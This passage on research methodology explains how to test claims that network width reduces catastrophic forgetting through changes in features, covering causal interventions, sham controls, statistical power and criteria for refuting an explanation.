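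An explanation can be tested by intervening on its proposed cause. Suppose the explanation is that width affects forgetting by altering how much the network's features change. One experiment holds width fixed and changes the scale of the network's output to raise or lower the amount of feature learning, which shows whether feature change affects forgetting. A second varies width while keeping the measured feature change equal, which shows whether feature change accounts for the effect of width.

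**Experiments should control for side effects.** Researchers should tune every network by the same procedure. Wide and narrow networks may need different numbers of steps to learn a task equally well, in which case no single comparison can match both training time and accuracy. Researchers should therefore run one comparison with equal steps and another with equal accuracy, and a result is more credible if it appears in both. An intervention on the weights or activations also needs a sham version, such as removing a random direction of the same size. Palit and colleagues used this control in their weight edits.

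**A test needs enough runs to detect the effect it measures.** If forgetting varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, about four runs per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a 1-point difference with the same probability takes about 63 runs per condition. Many of the reported effects of depth and width are this small, but most studies use around five runs.

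Researchers can find an explanation's limits by repeating the test with longer training, a deeper network and a different kind of data, changing one at a time. They should keep the original formula, rather than refit it in each setting, and record where its predictions become inaccurate.

**Researchers should state in advance which results would refute their explanation.** For example, they might propose that wide networks forget less because their features change less. If the intervention reduces feature change but not forgetting, in an experiment large enough to detect the predicted drop, feature change is not the cause in that setting. If forgetting responds to feature change, but wide networks still forget less when feature change is equal, feature change is a cause but does not fully explain the effect of width. If the intervention reduces forgetting but the result for 4,096 units falls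 outside the forecast range, the explanation may have the right cause but the wrong formula, and it needs a new prediction tested on new data before anyone relies on it.
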